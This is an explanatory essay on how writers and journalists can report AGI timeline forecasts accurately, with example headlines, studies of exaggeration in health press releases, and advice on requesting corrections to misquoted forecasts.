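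A writer short on space can cut the number of answers in each group first, but has to keep the 2116 date. Both groups were large, so few readers would conclude anything different without those numbers. The writer should keep the number if a poll had only 80 answers.

The differing result shouldn't be the most extreme number the writer can find, since in a big survey somebody always says "never". It should be about as well supported as the main result, and it should be the one that would most change the reader's conclusion. Sometimes it has to come from another source. On LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the experts' and superforecasters' medians for AGI are only three years apart, so quoting one beside the other adds almost nothing. Lifland and colleagues disagree with both by much more:

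> In April and May 2026, the median expert on a panel of several hundred gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 50% chance that they would agree by 2050. In November, a small forecasting group gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

This is too long for conversation. 80,000 Hours has a shorter summary, which is that experts consider AGI before 2030 "a realistic possibility" but many expect it to take much longer. It includes the most important part, that experts disagree, but a listener could take "realistic" to mean 5% or 40%.

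### Three headlines from one survey

Headlines have room for even less detail. These three are accurate, and all are based on the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| | Headline |
|---|---|
| Alarming | AI could beat humans at every task by 2027, researchers say |
| Dismissive | AI probably won't master every job this century, researchers say |
| Fair | 50% chance AI beats us at all tasks by 2047, all jobs by 2116: survey |

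A writer can find out which omission makes a headline misleading by restoring the missing details one at a time. Adding "2,778" before "researchers" would make the alarming headline more convincing, but adding the probability would remove most of the alarm, because the researchers gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027. The corrected headline, "10% chance AI beats humans at every task by 2027, researchers say", is only one word longer than the original.

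The "probably won't" in the dismissive headline already gives a rough probability, and it is right for 2100, because the forecast for every occupation doesn't reach 50% until 2116. But the headline omits the 2047 date for every task and the 10% chance, in that same forecast for occupations, of full automation by 2037.

The fair headline still omits the year of the survey. The first sentence of the story should give it, especially now that the answers are three years old. The 69-year gap will also puzzle readers, as it puzzled the researchers who ran the survey.

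It is better to give a forecast as a fixed year than as a number of years from now. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* includes the probability, but its headline ends "in 20 years", rounded down from about 23. Anyone who finds the story later and counts from the day they read it will get a different date.

### Leading with the early date

A 10% chance of AGI in the next few years can matter more than the median forecast. Suppose a government could spend £1 billion on preparations that would prevent £20 billion of damage if AGI arrived within three years, and would be useless otherwise. With a 10% chance of that, the preparations would prevent £2 billion of damage on average, so they are worth the £1 billion whether the median is 2040 or 2090. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that if 30% of experts said your aeroplane was going to explode and 70% said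 it wasn't, their disagreement wouldn't be a reason to board it.

The objection is that readers take the first date they see for the expected one. Croxton's headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year" gives no probability, so some readers will conclude that it probably will. They may then act as if it were nearly certain, for example by leaving university. If it doesn't arrive that year, they may decide that the experts were wrong, even though an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times in ten.

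Stating the probability answers most of this objection, and the precautionary argument depends on the number anyway. If the chance in the example were 4% instead of 10%, the preparations would save only £0.8 billion on average and wouldn't be worth the money. An official who reads that AGI "could" arrive by 2027 can't do this calculation.

If campaigners worry that people will shrug at "10%", it is better to explain in the next sentence why a 10% chance is serious, perhaps with the aeroplane example, than to hide the number and let readers imagine a bigger one.

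The early end of a survey forecast is also less reliable than it looks. The ESPAI average is higher than the median answer at early dates, so the typical researcher probably gave less than a 10% chance for 2027. AI Impacts advises in its FAQ that its figures be treated as rough estimates, which are often a reason for urgent further analysis more than for acting on the exact numbers.

A writer can therefore reasonably lead with an early date if the story is about a decision that early arrival would change, such as how to plan for emergencies, and if the same sentence gives the probability and the 50% date follows soon after. A general story about when experts expect AGI wouldn't qualify, because its readers want to know the middle of the range.

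### Leading with the late date

The same reasoning can justify starting with the late end. Someone considering ten years of medical training or running a pension fund needs to know how likely it is that the world will still need doctors and pensions. LEAP's answers imply roughly a 40% chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2065, which is a good reason not to cash in a pension. A late date may also be useful to readers who have often seen 2027 in headlines but never heard that many experts disagree.

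But a late date can lead readers to think AGI won't arrive before then. "Experts expect AGI around 2050" suggests that AGI is more than twenty years away, though the same experts' answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039. Stating the probability again solves the problem, because "Experts see a 40% chance of no AGI by 2065" is hard to read as reassurance about the 2030s.

Erring on the early side is easier to defend as a policy for governments than as a rule for writers. A government that prepares too early wastes money, while one that prepares too late may not get another chance. But readers make other decisions too, and some of the decisions people make when they expect AGI in two years are also hard to undo. Giving a probability lets readers decide for themselves which mistake is worse, instead of having the writer decide for them.

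### Preferring a group because of its record

A writer might quote only company leaders because their recent short-term predictions have been the most accurate, or dismiss AI researchers because of their mistakes. In 2022, researchers expected AI to be unable to write simple Python code until about 2027, but according to 80,000 Hours it could definitely do so by 2024. Superforecasters also badly misjudged how fast the computing power used for training would grow.

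Records like these are relevant, but they mostly cover questions about the next year or two, and doing well on those may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. One reason is that two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil can expect benchmark scores to rise as fast as Lifland does and still think that high scores will leave more work to do.

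A writer can put one group first but should tell readers what its record is for. "Company leaders, who have been closest to right about recent progress" is accurate, and readers can see that the record isn't for predicting AGI. The writer still has to give another group's date afterward. Choosing the group before looking at its forecast also helps. A writer who wouldn't have mentioned the record if the group had said 2070 is choosing the group for its forecast and using the record to justify the choice.

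### Where exaggeration enters the news

Exaggeration in a news story may have started with the source, though researchers often blame journalists. The best evidence comes from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, BMJ, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the research papers behind them and with any news coverage, 668 stories in all.

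They looked for three kinds of claim that went further than the paper: advice to readers, claims of causation where the study had found only a correlation, and conclusions about people from research on animals or cells.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
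| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

One explanation is that journalists copy exaggerations from press releases. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* describes reporters who have to write more in less time and routinely reuse press releases without enough checking. But the 2014 study couldn't prove this, because the press officer and the journalist might each have exaggerated an exciting paper independently. Sumner and colleagues also don't blame only press officers, since scientists usually help to draft the releases and approve them.

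*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The results for cause and effect were almost the same (82% against 16%), and those for animal research were similar (72% against 9%). The link for advice disappeared. This may be because "exaggerated advice" was a poor category. A press officer who adds a warning not to eat too much chocolate goes beyond the paper without exaggerating it.

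#### A trial of more careful wording

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices to test whether better press releases produce better news. They received 312 releases shortly before publication and assigned each to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase cancer risk" if the study was only observational. For the second, they suggested stating explicitly whether the study could show cause and effect. For the third, they made both suggestions, and for the fourth, they suggested only replacing an unimportant word. Press offices could refuse any suggestion. The team then examined 2,257 news stories.

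The effects were small when the groups were compared as randomly assigned. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the team had suggested better wording and 52% when it hadn't. Explicit statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% and 10% of stories, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. There was little contrast between the groups because many press offices had already started writing carefully without suggestions.

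The differences are much larger when one looks at what the published releases contained.

| | When the press release did this | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim in the story matched the evidence | 67% | 39% |
| Story stated whether the study could show cause and effect | 20% | Under 1% |

This comparison lacks random assignment. Press offices that write carefully may differ in other ways, such as which studies they publicise, so the table probably doesn't show the effect of wording alone. It does show that four stories in five left out an explicit statement about cause and effect even when the release included one, though they kept careful wording in the main claim more often.

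#### Does exaggeration get more coverage?

Press officers may fear that nobody will report a cautious release. In the trial, 55% of releases got coverage whether or not the team had suggested more accurate claims. The two earlier studies also found no clear advantage for exaggeration, but exaggerated releases did slightly better in all six comparisons, so a small advantage is quite possible. Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study of 129 releases, in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

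Press offices can change their habits. In the trial's sample, the share of draft releases on observational studies that warned about cause and effect rose from under 10% in 2014–15 to over 30%. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports an improvement, though this doesn't prove that the research on health news caused it.

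#### How far this applies to AGI forecasts

AGI forecasts are technical and their full results are long, so a busy journalist will probably start from the summary. Some errors began at the source, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's "23% chance", which it later withdrew. But the press itself changed Google DeepMind's "plausible" to "predicts". Nobody has counted how often each kind of error happens.

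A health release usually has a research paper behind it that a reader can check, while many AGI dates come from interviews, podcasts and speeches. The health studies covered news, not policy papers. They also measured claims that were too strong, whereas a writer can distort an AGI forecast in either direction.

The trial tested words such as "may" and "causes", not probabilities and dates. Adams and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for other kinds of caution but say this remains to be confirmed. The finding about coverage is the least safe to apply to AGI forecasts, because "wine may raise cancer risk" is about as interesting as "wine raises cancer risk", but "10% chance of AGI by 2027" might well attract fewer readers than "AGI by 2027".

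### Asking for a correction

The first step is to find the original and check which version the writer used, since a preprint and the published paper can differ. If the text names no source, you can ask for one, though in the case of von der Leyen's speech this took a formal request. It also helps to find where the mistake entered. If a journalist copied it accurately from a press release or blog post, whoever published it should correct it too, or other journalists will copy the mistake.

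Then quote the exact words that don't match and offer a replacement. For example, the review for RAND by Sarma and colleagues gives the correct 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but in one passage gives the term a different definition from ESPAI's. The wording seems to come from an older survey that Nick Bostrom helped to run, which used the same term for an easier milestone. A request could read:

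> Your review describes HLMI in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI as ...

The request leaves out speculation about motives and arguments about when AGI will arrive. An editor can check it in a minute and fix the error by pasting in one phrase. One could add that the correction would strengthen the review's own point. The passage is about how much wording affects forecasts, and it would be unsurprising if automating every job took far longer than matching a typical worker in most jobs.

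A replacement should also be about as long as the original, because an editor may not have room for a paragraph of context. PYMNTS put the heading "Human-Level AI May Arrive Decades Earlier Than Expected" above a paragraph about a forecast that had moved by 13 years. Changing "Decades" to "13 Years" would correct the heading and add only one character. The forecast for every occupation did move by decades, but the paragraph is about the forecast for tasks.

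Omissions are harder to get corrected because the editor can truthfully reply that the sentence is accurate. It is probably best to say what a reader would wrongly conclude and which missing result would change that conclusion. A complaint about a headline is worth sending to the editor as well as the reporter. Adams and colleagues note that different people normally write the headline and the story, so the reporter may agree with the complaint but be unable to fix it.

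### What forecasters can do in advance

Forecasters can prevent some misquotations by publishing the figures that people will want to compare. In its January correction, the AI Futures Project listed each author's forecasts separately and labelled the mode and the median. A reader who commented on the correction suggested a fixed scale for words such as "likely", like those intelligence analysts use, in which each word stands for a range of probabilities. Readers would then know whether "will likely arrive" meant 55% or 85%.

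Researchers can also address misunderstandings before they publish new results. AI Impacts published its FAQ before the 2024 survey results came out, and acknowledged that its terse post about the 2022 survey may have contributed to earlier confusion. The FAQ includes a map of how many people received each question, so readers can see why a survey of 2,778 researchers has only 774 answers on full automation.

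Quoting a title takes the same care as quoting the text. The title of AI Impacts' 2024 results describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". A reporter could quote only "sooner than we thought", but that would leave out "uncertain".

Most writers quoted only 2047, the date for tasks, although AI Impacts' blog post on the 2023 survey put the gap between tasks and occupations in the first of its six highlights. The paper's abstract makes the omission easy, because the sentence that gives 2047 makes sense without the one that gives 2116. A single sentence, such as "researchers gave even odds by 2047 or by 2116, depending on whether we asked about tasks or jobs", would be harder to quote selectively.
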